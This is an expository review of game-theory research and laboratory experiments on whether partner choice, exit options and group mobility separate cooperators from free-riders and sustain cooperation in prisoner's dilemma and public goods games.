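# Partner choice in cooperation games and whether it isolates free-riders and sustains norms

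## Cooperation games, free-riders and partner choice

Economists and biologists define cooperation as an act that costs one person something and gives someone else a larger benefit. Takács, Gross and colleagues (2021) call the cost *c* and the benefit *b* in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*. Two people who both cooperate end up better off than two who both refuse, but each would do better still by taking the other's benefit without cooperating. A player who does this is called a free-rider, or defector.

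Partner choice is any rule that lets players pick, keep, drop or refuse the people they play with. Since nobody wants a free-rider for a partner, cooperators should group together, leaving free-riders with one another or with nobody. Whether this happens, and whether cooperation then lasts, depends on the rules for joining and leaving, the payoffs and what players know about each other. Most of the evidence comes from two games that people play for money in laboratories and online.

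### The two games

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) gave each player 4 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 points and the cooperator lost 1. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does (7 against 4, or 1 against −1). If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each instead of the 4 they would have got by cooperating.

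The public goods game extends the problem to a group. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) uses a version in which four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Each contributed token pays 0.4 to every player, so it creates 1.6 in total but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four give everything, each ends with 32. If nobody gives, each keeps 20. A lone free-rider among three full contributors ends with 44 while the contributors get 24 each, and a lone full contributor among three free-riders gets 8.

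### What happens without partner choice

The baseline for judging partner choice is the ordinary version of these games, with a known number of rounds and partners whom the players cannot choose. Cooperation in these versions typically starts at 50–60% and falls to about 10% in the last few rounds. Wang and colleagues take this pattern from John Ledyard's 1995 survey of public goods experiments and call it broadly replicated.

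However, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) pooled earlier experiments in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that the parameters of the repeated game significantly affect initial cooperation. Backward induction, the standard theory, predicts no such effect, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to build goodwill in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Since initial cooperation varies with the game, a partner-choice experiment needs its own control group without partner choice.

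The behavior of conditional cooperators, players who cooperate as long as enough others do, explains the fall in cooperation better than the idea that players slowly learn that free-riding pays. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to conditional cooperators cutting their contributions when they have to play with a mix of other types, particularly free-riders. As evidence against the learning explanation, Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment in which James Andreoni restarted the game and cooperation came back, which should not happen if players had simply learned to free-ride.

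Fischbacher and Gächter tested this explanation on 140 students in Zurich. Each student stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three group members, from 0 to 20 tokens. The answers affected how much money they earned. Based on these answers, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 12% raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, and 10% fitted no pattern. The same students also played ten rounds in groups that the experimenters reshuffled each time, and guessed what the others would give. Contributions began at about 8 of the 20 tokens and fell by about 0.64 a round, to roughly 2 tokens in the last round.

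In the tables, most conditional cooperators give somewhat less than the others do, and only 13 of the 140 students fitted the pattern of a perfect matcher. The average table comes to about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 for each token that the others give. If everyone followed that rule and expected the last round's average to repeat itself, average contributions would fall from 8 tokens to 4.4, then 2.8, then 2.1. Contributions actually fell more slowly, partly because people revised their expectations only part of the way each round.

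Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the game with different kinds of player. Contributions held steady when all players were perfect matchers with realistic expectations. They fell in a population of identical, average, slightly stingy conditional cooperators, even without free-riders. Adding free-riders sped up the decline, and the simulations reproduced the continued fall in the last rounds only with a mix of types.

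This evidence suggests that using partner choice to exclude free-riders would slow the decline in cooperation but not stop it. Stopping it would also require getting under-matchers to contribute as much as the others. However, the result comes from one student population playing with anonymous strangers, so the players had no lasting relationships to protect.

### The arithmetic of assortment

How much sorting do cooperators need before cooperation pays? Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, reviews models in which each player always cooperates or always defects, and the type that earns more becomes more common. Call *p* the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator, and *q* the chance that a defector does. A cooperator always pays *c* and receives *b* with chance *p*, so the average is *pb* − *c*. A defector pays nothing and averages *qb*. Cooperators therefore out-earn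 defectors only if

(*p* − *q*) × *b* > *c*.

Bergstrom calls *p* − *q* the index of assortativity, or assortment in plainer terms. If players meet at random, cooperators and defectors have the same chance of meeting a cooperator, so *p* − *q* is zero and defectors earn exactly *c* more than cooperators, however large *b* is.

Take *b* = 2 and *c* = 1. Two cooperators then earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and in a mixed pair the defector gets 2 and the cooperator −1. With a population split evenly between the types:

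| Chance a cooperator meets a cooperator | Chance a defector meets a cooperator | Difference | Cooperator's average | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The break-even point is a difference of one half. Moderate sorting, as in the second row, helps cooperators and still leaves them behind.

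The four-player public goods game has the same threshold. A token costs its giver 0.6 net and gives the other three players 1.2 in total, so the ratio is again one to two. The payoffs in Wang and colleagues' game do not fit the simple formula exactly, because the gain from defecting is larger against a cooperator than against another defector. By direct calculation, cooperators in that game need a difference of between 0.4 and 0.5, which gets closer to 0.5 as the number of cooperators rises.

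Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule, which predicts when an animal will make a sacrifice for a relative, with relatedness in place of *p* − *q*. Bergstrom shows that the index is one half for full siblings. When the benefit is twice the cost, the index must exceed one half, so strangers who choose their partners have to sort themselves more strongly than siblings are sorted by birth. The rule also held in simulations where groups formed and changed on their own. In *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* (2017), cooperators became more common when measured assortment times *b* exceeded *c*.

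Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert, in *Positive and negative selective assortment* (2025), distinguish structural assortment, in which like types end up near each other without choosing to (because offspring stay close to their parents, for instance), from selective assortment, in which a player picks a partner from several candidates. Suppose half the population cooperates and each player picks a partner of their own type if one is available. With two candidates, cooperators are 0.5 more likely than defectors, in absolute probability, to be paired with a cooperator. With three, the difference is 0.75. A few candidates are therefore enough to produce strong assortment, provided that players can recognise each other's types. The model also has defectors choosing other defectors, which they would be unlikely to do unless cooperators turned them down.

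The weak point of partner choice is identifying other players' types. Bergstrom argues that if every player's type were visible and groups could refuse entry, cooperators would admit only cooperators and the two types would live apart. He also describes a model with imperfect labels, in which everyone is labelled a cooperator or a defector and prefers a partner labelled a cooperator. Apparent cooperators therefore pair with each other, leaving apparent defectors to do the same. Sobkowicz's *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation* (2003) gives the formulas for this model. If the labels are right for 80% of each type and half the population cooperates, a cooperator meets a cooperator 68% of the time and a defector does so 32% of the time. The difference of 0.36 is too small for cooperators to do better than defectors when *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, even though an even split is the most favourable mix.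 The labels would have to be right a little over 85% of the time before cooperators could get ahead.

The labels also become less informative as cooperation spreads. When nearly everyone cooperates, most people labelled "defector" are mislabelled cooperators, so a real defector matched with them does very well. The difference shrinks towards zero, defectors return, and the best outcome in Bergstrom's model is a stable mixture of both types.

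Sobkowicz changes only the rule for refusing a partner. Players know their own type, so a cooperator with the wrong tag refuses an apparent defector and goes without a partner. With the same payoffs and the same 80% labels, the difference near full cooperation rises from zero to 0.6, and a population made up entirely of cooperators can now keep defectors out.

### Selection and the exit threat

These calculations assume that each player has a fixed type. Partner choice then helps through selection, by matching players with their own type so that cooperators benefit from each other's cooperation, but no one changes how they behave. Partner choice can also work through the exit threat, where a player who would otherwise defect cooperates because their partner could leave. Wang and colleagues describe both routes. They write that denying defectors a partner implicitly punishes them, and that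 cooperators protect their own willingness to cooperate by avoiding defectors.

The threat of leaving deters a free-rider only if the free-rider loses something when a partner leaves. With the same payoffs of 4, 7, 1 and −1, suppose a free-rider's partner leaves after one defection. If nobody else will play, and a player without a partner earns nothing, the free-rider's total stays at 7, and a cooperator in a steady pair passes it in the second round with 8. If the free-rider instead meets a new cooperator every round who doesn't know about the earlier defections, the free-rider earns 7 each time and has no reason to change. The two situations differ in the outside option, which is what a player earns by not playing with a given partner or group, and in reputation, which is information about a player's past choices that reaches people who have not yet played with that player.

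The two routes are harder to tell apart in real data than to define. An effective exit threat may leave no trace, since nobody leaves a partner who behaves, while frequent partner changes may mean that the threat has failed and selection is sustaining cooperation instead. Similarity between neighbours in a network is not enough to show selection, because people who interact also influence each other; Takács and colleagues list influence and partner selection as rival explanations for this pattern. The final round of an experiment offers a clue, because nobody can drop a partner after it. A player who cooperated only to keep partners should stop, while one with a cooperative disposition and like-minded partners need not. The clue is imperfect, since conditional cooperators who expect others to defect at the end will defect too.

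### Three questions

Cases of partner choice differ in their rules, their players and their setting, and three questions make them comparable.

Assortment measures how far cooperators and free-riders have separated. To show separation, it has to be higher than random matching would produce, because a group in which 90% cooperate contains many pairs of cooperators even if nobody chose their partner.

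A higher average doesn't show that cooperation lasted, because it can come from a better start followed by the usual fall. Wang and colleagues make this distinction about their own results when they describe cooperation under one set of payoffs as "promoted, but not sustained". Whether cooperation lasted depends on how it compares with the baseline decline over the whole game, including the end.

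Free-riders reform when they start cooperating and continue to do so. Group averages cannot show whether this has happened, because an average also rises when free-riders leave the group. Evidence of reform has to come from tracking the same individuals over time.

Showing that partner choice separates cooperators from free-riders is not enough to show that it sustains a norm. In the game theory that Bergstrom reviews, a self-policing norm prescribes both how each player should act and punishment for anyone who acts otherwise. Separation can occur without either, since cooperators and free-riders may each carry on as before in separate groups. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019) point out in *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas* that segregation does not compel free-riders to change. Nor does it guarantee that cooperators will keep cooperating among themselves, because many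 of them give a little less than they receive.

Refusing a partner can still serve as the punishment in a norm. Fines and reprisals usually make the punisher worse off, so everyone would rather let others do the punishing, a problem Bergstrom discusses at length. By contrast, a cooperator who drops a defector in the game with payoffs of 4, 7, 1 and −1 avoids losing a point every round. But refusal works as a sanction only if it leaves the free-rider worse off than cooperating would have, and a free-rider with plenty of other willing partners loses nothing.

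## Repeated games in which a player may leave

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked how much cooperation can survive when a free-rider can always find another willing partner. They had in mind workers who shirk, quit and find a new employer, and borrowers who default and move to a city where no lender knows them.

Their model has a very large population. Anyone without a partner joins a pool and meets another member of it at random. The two play a prisoner's dilemma, see what the other did, and each decide whether to stay. If either leaves, both return to the pool. Partnerships also end when a player dies, which happens with some probability in every round, and a newcomer replaces anyone who dies. Players remember their full history with their current partner but know nothing about what that partner did with other people.

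Two players who cannot leave each other can sustain cooperation with a strategy called grim trigger, in which each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. A defector gains in one round but does worse in every later round, so if both players care enough about later rounds, neither wants to defect first. This punishment works only if the defector stays, and in the new model the defector leaves before the partner can punish.

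### Why cooperation cannot start at the first meeting

A player earns *T* for defecting against a cooperator, *R* when both cooperate, *P* when both defect and *S* for cooperating against a defector, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. If everyone else cooperates on meeting a new partner, a player can defect in the first round, leave, and repeat this with each new partner. That player earns *T* every round for life, while the players being cheated average at most *R*. So a population in which everyone cooperates at the first meeting cannot be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) both fail for this reason. In any equilibrium of the model, some players must defect when they first meet someone.

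This defect-and-leave strategy is known as hit-and-run. A population of only hit-and-run players is in equilibrium, because someone who meets only defectors about to leave can do no better than defect. But the equilibrium is fragile. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara introduce a few players who defect in the first round, stay if the partner also defected, and cooperate from the second round on. These entrants earn *P* against hit-and-run players, as everyone else does. When two entrants meet, they stay together and earn *R* in each later round. The entrants therefore do better on average, and their strategy spreads.

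### Opening with defection

The remedy comes from the entrants' strategy. Everyone defects for the first *t* rounds of each new partnership and cooperates after that, and everyone leaves a partner who departs from this pattern. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara call the opening rounds trust-building, and later writers call them hazing.

The arithmetic is easiest if partners never die and leavers find a new partner at once. Players value a payoff one round from now at δ times the same payoff today, where δ lies between 0 and 1, so a patient player has a δ close to 1. Take a player who has got through the opening rounds and is thinking of defecting. Doing so earns *T* instead of *R*, a gain of *T* − *R*. The partner leaves, and the player spends the next *t* rounds in a new partnership earning *P* where the old one would have paid *R*. After that the payoff is *R* again, exactly as if nothing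 had happened. The player therefore compares one immediate gain with *t* later losses of *R* − *P*, and cooperation holds if

δ(*R* − *P*)(1 + δ + … + δ^(*t*−1)) ≥ *T* − *R*.

No other way of breaking the pattern does better. Cooperating during the opening rounds earns *S* and ends the partnership, while leaving early only restarts the opening rounds. Repeated cheating doesn't help either, since the player faces the same choice in each new partnership. In *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025) proved for a more general version of the game that a player who cannot gain by deviating once cannot gain by deviating many times.

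If *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, a player gains 2 by defecting and gives up 2 in each opening round, so the condition becomes δ + δ² + … + δ^*t* ≥ 1. With one opening round, this requires δ ≥ 1, which no player satisfies. With two, it requires δ + δ² ≥ 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62. The game with payoffs of 4, 7, 1 and −1 from the previous section has the same thresholds, because the gain and the loss there both equal 3.

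The table shows this for up to four opening rounds. The last two columns assume δ = 0.9 and give averages in which later rounds count for less.

| Opening rounds of defection | Smallest δ at which cooperation holds | Average for a player who follows the pattern | Average for a player who always defects at the first cooperative round and leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | none | 2.80 | 2.89 |
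| 2 | 0.62 | 2.62 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 2.46 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 2.31 | 1.64 |

One opening round is not quite enough to sustain cooperation. More opening rounds let less patient players cooperate, but only down to a limit of (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), which is 0.5 here and is the same as the limit for grim trigger when partners cannot leave. The freedom to leave rules out cooperation only for players who are barely patient enough to cooperate when they cannot leave, but it lowers everyone else's payoffs.

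If partnerships can end by chance, the condition has the same form, but δ must be read as the probability that the partnership survives a round. In Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model, δ is the probability that one player survives a round. A partnership survives only if both players do, so δ² replaces δ in the condition. Two opening rounds are then enough if each player's chance of surviving a round is at least about 0.79.

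### What the opening rounds cost

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, partners who both defect in their first two rounds each earn 4 points less than if they had cooperated from the start. Partners who never die or cheat lose these points only once, but when partnerships end by chance, people lose them again with each new partner. If a partnership has a 90% chance of surviving each round, then at any moment 19% of pairs are in their first two rounds and defecting, even if nobody has ever cheated. With four opening rounds of defection, the share is 34%.

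The burden falls on honest players because strangers cannot tell why someone is looking for a partner. A player whose partner has died goes through the same opening rounds as one who has just cheated someone. Even a very limited form of reputation helps. Fujiwara-Greve, Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzuki (2012) added a reference letter, which confirms that a player's last partnership got as far as cooperating. Partners are willing to write such letters even when doing so somewhat lowers their own payoff, and the letters reduce the number of opening rounds.

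A wait between partners can also deter defection. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara borrow this idea from the economics of unemployment, where workers do not shirk because a sacked worker may be out of a job for some time. If players who leave may fail to find a partner, and earn nothing while they wait, cooperation from the first meeting can be an equilibrium. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, suppose a defector always sits out one round and earns zero. The defector gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, so defecting brings no overall gain if δ is at least two-thirds. In network games, the payoff from having no tie deters defection in the same way.

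A mixed population can have the same effect. In one of their numerical examples, *T* = 60, *R* = 55, *P* = 0, *S* = −1 and each player has a 95% chance of surviving a round. Some players cooperate from the first meeting, and others defect once and then cooperate. Two players of the same type stay together until one dies. When players of different types meet, the early cooperator loses 1 point, the other gains 60, and the partnership ends. The two types earn the same when roughly 88% of the players in the pool are early cooperators. If early cooperators exceed that share, the others find more players to exploit and do better, which moves the mixture back toward 88%.

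Early cooperators tolerate occasional exploitation because their good partnerships last and their bad ones end after a round. By direct calculation, they spend about 99% of their rounds with other early cooperators, although 12% of the strangers they meet will cheat them. Players have no labels and cannot recognise one another, so all of the assortment comes from bad matches being short. The mixture also averages about 54 points per round, compared with just under 50 when everyone opens with a defection.

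The example depends on a small temptation. Defecting on a cooperator earns only 5 points more than cooperating, while mutual cooperation earns 55 points more than mutual defection. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove that such mixtures exist if survival is likely enough and the early cooperators open with slightly fewer defections than a uniform population would need. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the temptation is as large as the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. By direct calculation, players who cooperate from the first meeting then earn less than players who defect once first, whatever the mixture of the two.

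### What evolves when players can leave

These games have several equilibria, including some without any cooperation, and the analysis so far doesn't show which one a population would reach. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) studied this by simulation in *Repeated games with partner choice*. Each of their 100 simulated players follows a small program with a few internal states. Each state has an action (cooperate, defect or leave), and the partner's last move determines which state comes next. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner *b*. After each round, pairs break up at random with probability 1 − δ, and newly matched players know nothing about each other. Players with higher earnings have more offspring, and random mutations change the programs. The researchers ran the simulation both with and without the option to leave, over a wide range of *b* and δ.

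Cooperation was at least as high when players could leave as when they could not for every combination tested, and 42% higher on average over the whole range. The paper warns against reading much into the exact number, because it depends on the choice to stop at *b* = 6. The difference would have been larger if the range had stopped at 5 and a bit smaller if it had stopped at 7. Even under the best conditions, players cooperated in less than 80% of rounds on average.

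Cooperation stays incomplete because no strategy lasts. In a population where everyone cooperates, nobody has to leave a defector, so a mutant that has lost the ability to leave does just as well as the rest and can spread by chance. Defectors can then exploit it, and cooperation collapses. Graser and colleagues show that every strategy is vulnerable to this kind of two-step takeover, with or without the option to leave, but the option changes how long the population spends in each phase.

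A population gets out of the bad phase faster when players can leave. If they can't, a population of defectors recovers only if mutants appear who would answer cooperation with cooperation, and if partnerships last long enough to reward a player for cooperating first. If they can leave, the population can also recover another way, however short partnerships are. Hit-and-run players, who defect and then leave, earn the same as other defectors and can drift into the majority. Once they have, a player who defects once, stays and then cooperates does better than they do, as in the earlier argument about entrants.

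Cooperation can also be more robust when players can leave. Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that both open with one defection and then cooperate. One responds to cheating by leaving, and the other by staying and defecting forever. When constant defectors are very rare, staying holds them back more, because it ties each defector to a partner it can't exploit again, whereas leaving frees the defector to exploit someone new. When defectors are more common, leaving holds them back more. Players who use the leaving strategy end up in lasting partnerships with each other, so the pool of unmatched players fills with defectors, who then mostly meet each other.

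A player who has just been cheated does better to leave than to stay, unless nearly everyone in the pool is a constant defector. Graser and colleagues calculate the break-even share of defectors in the pool as (*b* − 1)/(*b* − δ), which is 91% for *b* = 3 and δ = 0.8. When constant defectors are that common, they already earn more than either kind of cooperator, so whenever cooperation is spreading, players who leave do better than those who stay and retaliate.

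In the simulations, each player keeps the same program until the program mutates or the player is replaced, so defectors do not reform. Cooperation rises because cooperators have more offspring. The increase is therefore due to selection in the sense of the previous section, although the prospect of losing a partner determines which programs survive.

### Games with restarts

Computer scientists have recently studied the same problem under the name "repeated games with restarts". In *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, Berker and Conitzer (2024) consider large anonymous markets, including ones where the players are trading bots, which can hide their identity more easily than people can. In their model, everyone follows one agreed sequence of actions, and a player whose partner departs from it starts again with someone new.

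If the game has actions between full cooperation and defection, partners need not defect throughout the opening. Fleischmann and colleagues give an example in which two full cooperators earn 8 each, two half-hearted cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector earns 17 against a full cooperator and 11 against a half-hearted one. Suppose partners defect in round one, cooperate half-heartedly in round two and cooperate fully from round three. A player who always cheats in round two and then starts again earns 1 and then 11, an average of 6 per round. Cheating in round three instead gives 1, 2 and 17, an average of about 6.7. Patient players do better by sticking to the sequence, which gives them 8 per round from the third round onwards.

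Berker and Conitzer showed that finding the working opening that loses the least payoff is NP-hard, even if the game is symmetric and both partners always do the same thing. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Fleischmann and colleagues extended the analysis to partners who do different things, and found games in which the opening that loses the least payoff treats the two partners unequally. In one of these games, the players are in identical positions, but that opening gives one of them 50 and the other 5.

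*Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies whether a population would find a good sequence without agreeing on it beforehand. It uses a standard model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Each player follows a fixed sequence of actions, then repeats the last one forever. When two players' actions differ, both restart their sequences. The two stay together, so the model includes the loss from starting over but not the sorting that comes from changing partners.

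The examples use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With sequences of three actions, either everyone ends up defecting for ever or everyone ends up defecting twice and then cooperating, depending on the starting mixture. At δ = 0.9, everyone ends up defecting for ever only if permanent defectors initially outnumber players who defect twice and then cooperate by more than 1.42 to 1. If sequences can be longer and players are very patient, the share of starting mixtures that end in permanent defection shrinks towards zero.

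With seven actions and very patient players, 17 sequences are stable, and 16 of them end in cooperation. Only one of those 16 has the minimum of two defections followed by nothing but cooperation. Russell and colleagues started simulated populations from 100,000 random mixtures and found that the sequences populations reached most often had longer openings than necessary. In a random mixture, many players wait longer than two rounds to cooperate, and they cheat anyone who starts after two. Populations therefore do reach cooperation, but they tend to give up more than necessary to get there.

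### Leaving in the laboratory

R. Thomas Boone and Michael Macy ran an experiment, described in a survey by Guido and colleagues, that comes close to the separable prisoner's dilemma. People played a card game similar to a prisoner's dilemma against simulated partners, and some could leave at any time and get a new partner at random. Those who could leave cooperated no more than those who could not. In a 1999 follow-up, Boone and Macy proposed that the average hid two opposite reactions. In their account, competitive players cheated and left before their partner could retaliate, the hit-and-run play that the theory predicts, while cooperative players used the option to find a stable partner.

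This is some evidence of separation, but total cooperation did not rise and there was no sign that free-riders changed. However, nobody in the experiment could hurt a real person, and the only money was a fixed prize for the top performers, which rewards people for outscoring others and might well encourage hit-and-run play.

Pat Barclay and Nichola Raihani (2015) compared two ways of leaving a partner in a prisoner's dilemma where players could also pay to punish each other. Some players could sit out a round but had to return to the same partner, while others could switch to a new one. Guido and colleagues report that players who could not switch cooperated less. Those players were also more likely to respond to a defection by punishing than by withdrawing, whereas players who could switch did so about as often as they punished. The option to find a new partner can therefore increase cooperation,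 at least when players can also punish.

In most of the other experiments there is no new partner, and leaving means taking a fixed payment. John Orbell and Robyn Dawes (1993) had people play a prisoner's dilemma once. Some had to play, while others could take zero instead, which was better than the result of mutual defection. According to Guido and colleagues, people earned significantly more when they had the choice, and those who chose to play cooperated more often. Defectors tended to assume that their partner would defect too, so they chose not to play. People's expectations therefore separated defectors from cooperators without anyone having to recognise them, but the free-riders who didn't play learned nothing about cooperating.

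Esther Hauk (2003) found the same advantage for voluntary play over ten rounds, in which people could also avoid partners they knew had cheated. When she made the outside option worse than mutual defection, cooperation was far lower than when playing was compulsory or when the outside option was attractive. People did use the worse option to punish defectors, and in theory it should have made the threat of exit a stronger sanction. Guido and colleagues suspect that cooperation was lower partly because mutual defection paid a positive amount in that version and a negative amount in the others, so players had less reason to escape it.

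In an earlier version of the game, Hauk and Rosemarie Nagel (2001) let one player force an unwilling partner to play. Many of those forced to play ended up cooperating, which is the closest any of these two-person games came to reforming free-riders. Still, cooperation among those who played was highest when either player could opt out. Free-riders who stay away do not spoil the game for others, but they also miss the experience that might have changed them.

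Alistair Wilson and Hong Wu (2017) tested exit as a threat in a joint production game with no fixed end, where players could not perfectly observe what their partner had done. Either player could end the relationship permanently and take an outside payment. Cooperation was higher when players could leave, and Guido and colleagues report that the size of the outside payment made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which cooperation depends on how much a defector loses.

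### Entry and exit compared

In a repeated game, leaving after one round also means not entering the next, so a rise in cooperation could come from selection, the threat of exit, or both. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, separated these two effects by having people play only once.

The experiment used a two-player public goods game. Each player had 20 tokens. A token kept was worth 3 points to its owner, and a token given was worth 2 points to each player. A player therefore earned 60 points, minus one for each token given, plus two for each token the partner gave. Each player earned 80 points if both gave everything and 60 if neither gave anything. In the baseline version, everyone had to play. In the entry version, players first chose between playing and taking 61 points, and the game took place only if both chose to play. In the exit version, players contributed, saw what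 their partner had given, and could then withdraw. If either withdrew, both got 61 points.

Purely selfish players would give nothing in the baseline and entry versions, and one or two tokens at most in the exit version. The results at the University of Nottingham were very different for one of the three:

| | Baseline | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who made a contribution decision | 68 | 68 | 68 |
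| Average contribution, share of tokens | 22% | 22% | 47% |
| People who gave nothing | 43% | 50% | 25% |

The exit option more than doubled contributions, and the share of people who gave everything rose from 6% to 24%. The entry option had no effect on average contributions.

One possible reason is that an outside payment of 61 points was too small to tempt free-riders away, as 86% of people in the entry version chose to play. Nosenzo and Tufano therefore ran it again with 154 new people and a payment of 70 points. Only half of them chose to play, and those who got to play still gave 22%.

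Nosenzo and Tufano could check why the sorting failed. Before the main game, everyone had played a short prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and had guessed how many others would cooperate in reply to cooperation. People who cooperated in reply themselves expected 48% of others to do so, and people who defected expected 31%. Cooperators were more optimistic, as Orbell and Dawes's explanation requires. But neither people's own type nor their guess reliably predicted whether they chose to play, and the only trait that did was a willingness to take risks. Nosenzo and Tufano attribute the disagreement with Orbell and Dawes to the many differences in design, without settling on one. Only 38 people made a contribution decision in the second entry version, so that version could have missed a modest effect.

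People who had given more than their partner used the exit option in 80% of cases, and those who had given the same or less stayed in 90%. Much of this was in their own interest, because anyone whose partner gives half as much as they do, or less, earns at most 60 points by staying and 61 by withdrawing. A full free-rider whose partner has given something can therefore expect the partner to leave, which removes the whole gain from free-riding.

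The exit option also makes generosity almost free of risk, which could produce the same result. Someone who gives all 20 tokens to a free-rider ends up with 40 points in the baseline but 61 with the option to withdraw, so people who wanted to cooperate but feared being exploited can try it. Nosenzo and Tufano acknowledge this but still regard the disciplining of free-riders as the main cause. The fall in the number of people who gave nothing is consistent with either explanation, since some of those people may have been wary cooperators. Each person took part in only one version of the game, so the data cannot show whether the option changed any particular free-rider's behaviour.

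The higher contributions also raised earnings only slightly, because players withdrew so often. In 26 of the 34 pairs with an exit option, at least one player withdrew and each player got 61 points. Even if the other eight pairs had contributed everything, the average would have been about 65.5 points, compared with roughly 64.4 in the baseline, where people contributed less than half as much. In a game played once, a partner's withdrawal comes too late to change the free-rider's behavior.

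## Moving between groups, and voting on who belongs

A player who leaves a two-player partnership goes back to a pool of strangers or takes a fixed payment, while a player who leaves a group can first look at the other groups and join the one doing best. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that this freedom could lead to the right supply of local public goods such as schools and parks, because residents would move to the town that suited them. Experiments based on his idea let people change groups whenever they like. Others also give group members a say in who joins or stays.

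### The chase

Ehrhart and Keser (1999), in *Mobility and Cooperation*, ran the first of these experiments, with 90 students at the University of Karlsruhe. Each population of nine students played a public goods game for 30 rounds, starting in three groups of three. Players received 10 tokens a round and could keep each one for 1 point or contribute it to their group. From the second round on, before contributing, they chose whether to stay in their group, join another or start a new one. Moving cost 5 points. When choosing, players could see the size and average contribution of every group in every earlier round, but not what individual members had given.

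A contributed token paid 0.65 to each member of a group of two and 0.33 to each member of a group of nine, so its total value rose from 1.3 to 3. The nine players therefore earned most if they all stayed together and gave everything. A selfish player would give nothing and never pay to move.

An example shows why players moved anyway. Four people who all give everything earn 22 points each, while a free-rider in a group where nobody contributes earns 10. If the free-rider pays 5 points to join the four, he or she earns 25 points in the first round, after the fee, and 30 in later rounds. The four contributors drop from 22 points to 20, because each member now gets less from the same contributions. A newcomer who gave everything would have raised their earnings to 25 points each.

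The contributors can respond by giving less or by leaving. Leaving is expensive, since a founder who gives all 10 tokens alone gets back only 7 points and pays 5 for the move. Players still founded 32 new groups, and in 21 of them the lone founder gave everything, although nobody else benefited. Ehrhart and Keser interpret this as a signal of willingness to cooperate, which players in other groups could see before their next move. Others joined these founders. Contributions then fell, members left, and the cycle started again.

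High and low contributors moved about equally often, but at different points in the cycle. People who gave more over the whole game tended to leave larger groups and enter smaller ones than people who gave less (correlations with group size of 0.42 and −0.39). High contributors had usually given at least the group's average before they left, while low contributors had usually given less.

Each population made 41 moves on average, and the groups never settled. Cooperators separated from free-riders only until the free-riders followed them. Contributions averaged 5.17 of the 10 tokens and fell only slightly over 30 rounds, whereas they usually collapse in fixed groups. But Ehrhart and Keser ran no version without movement, so the experiment cannot show how much of this was due to the freedom to move. In *Mobile Social Dilemmas in an Experiment*, Kobayashi (2014) compared several levels of mobility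 with 168 participants. More mobility sped up this cycle but did not change the level of cooperation.

### Leaving free-riders who do no harm

Contributors in Karlsruhe had a financial reason to leave when free-riders joined, since each one lowered their earnings. Robbett (2016), in *Community dynamics in the lab*, removed that reason in half the sessions. Nine people moved among six locations for 65 rounds, and each received 25 tokens per round. Entering a new location cost 5 tokens for three of the locations and 15 for the other three. Five people received a high return from contributions, and the other four received only 0.15 per token.

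In the crowded version, the high return was 1 for a person alone and fell by 0.08 with each additional member, to 0.36 in a group of nine. In the uncrowded version, it stayed at 0.8 in any group of two or more, so a free-rider who joined such a group did not reduce the other members' earnings, and no set of players could gain by leaving a group of all nine.

People took 19.5% of their opportunities to move in the crowded version and 10.5% in the uncrowded one. Robbett attributes about 46% of the movement to crowding and at least part of the rest to an unwillingness to be around people who do not contribute. Among high-return players in the uncrowded version, each additional move was associated with 92 fewer points in total earnings, about two rounds' pay.

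In four of the nine uncrowded sessions, however, people moved more than 15% of the time, nearly as often as in the crowded version. In the other five, they moved as rarely as 1% of the time, and everyone lived in a single community in 74% of observations. People occasionally left the common group but usually came back. Total contributions averaged 49 tokens in the last round before such a group broke up and 66.5 in the first round after it re-formed. Robbett suggests that people left temporarily to push contributions back up. The fresh start may explain some of the increase, since a restart alone raised contributions in Andreoni's experiment.

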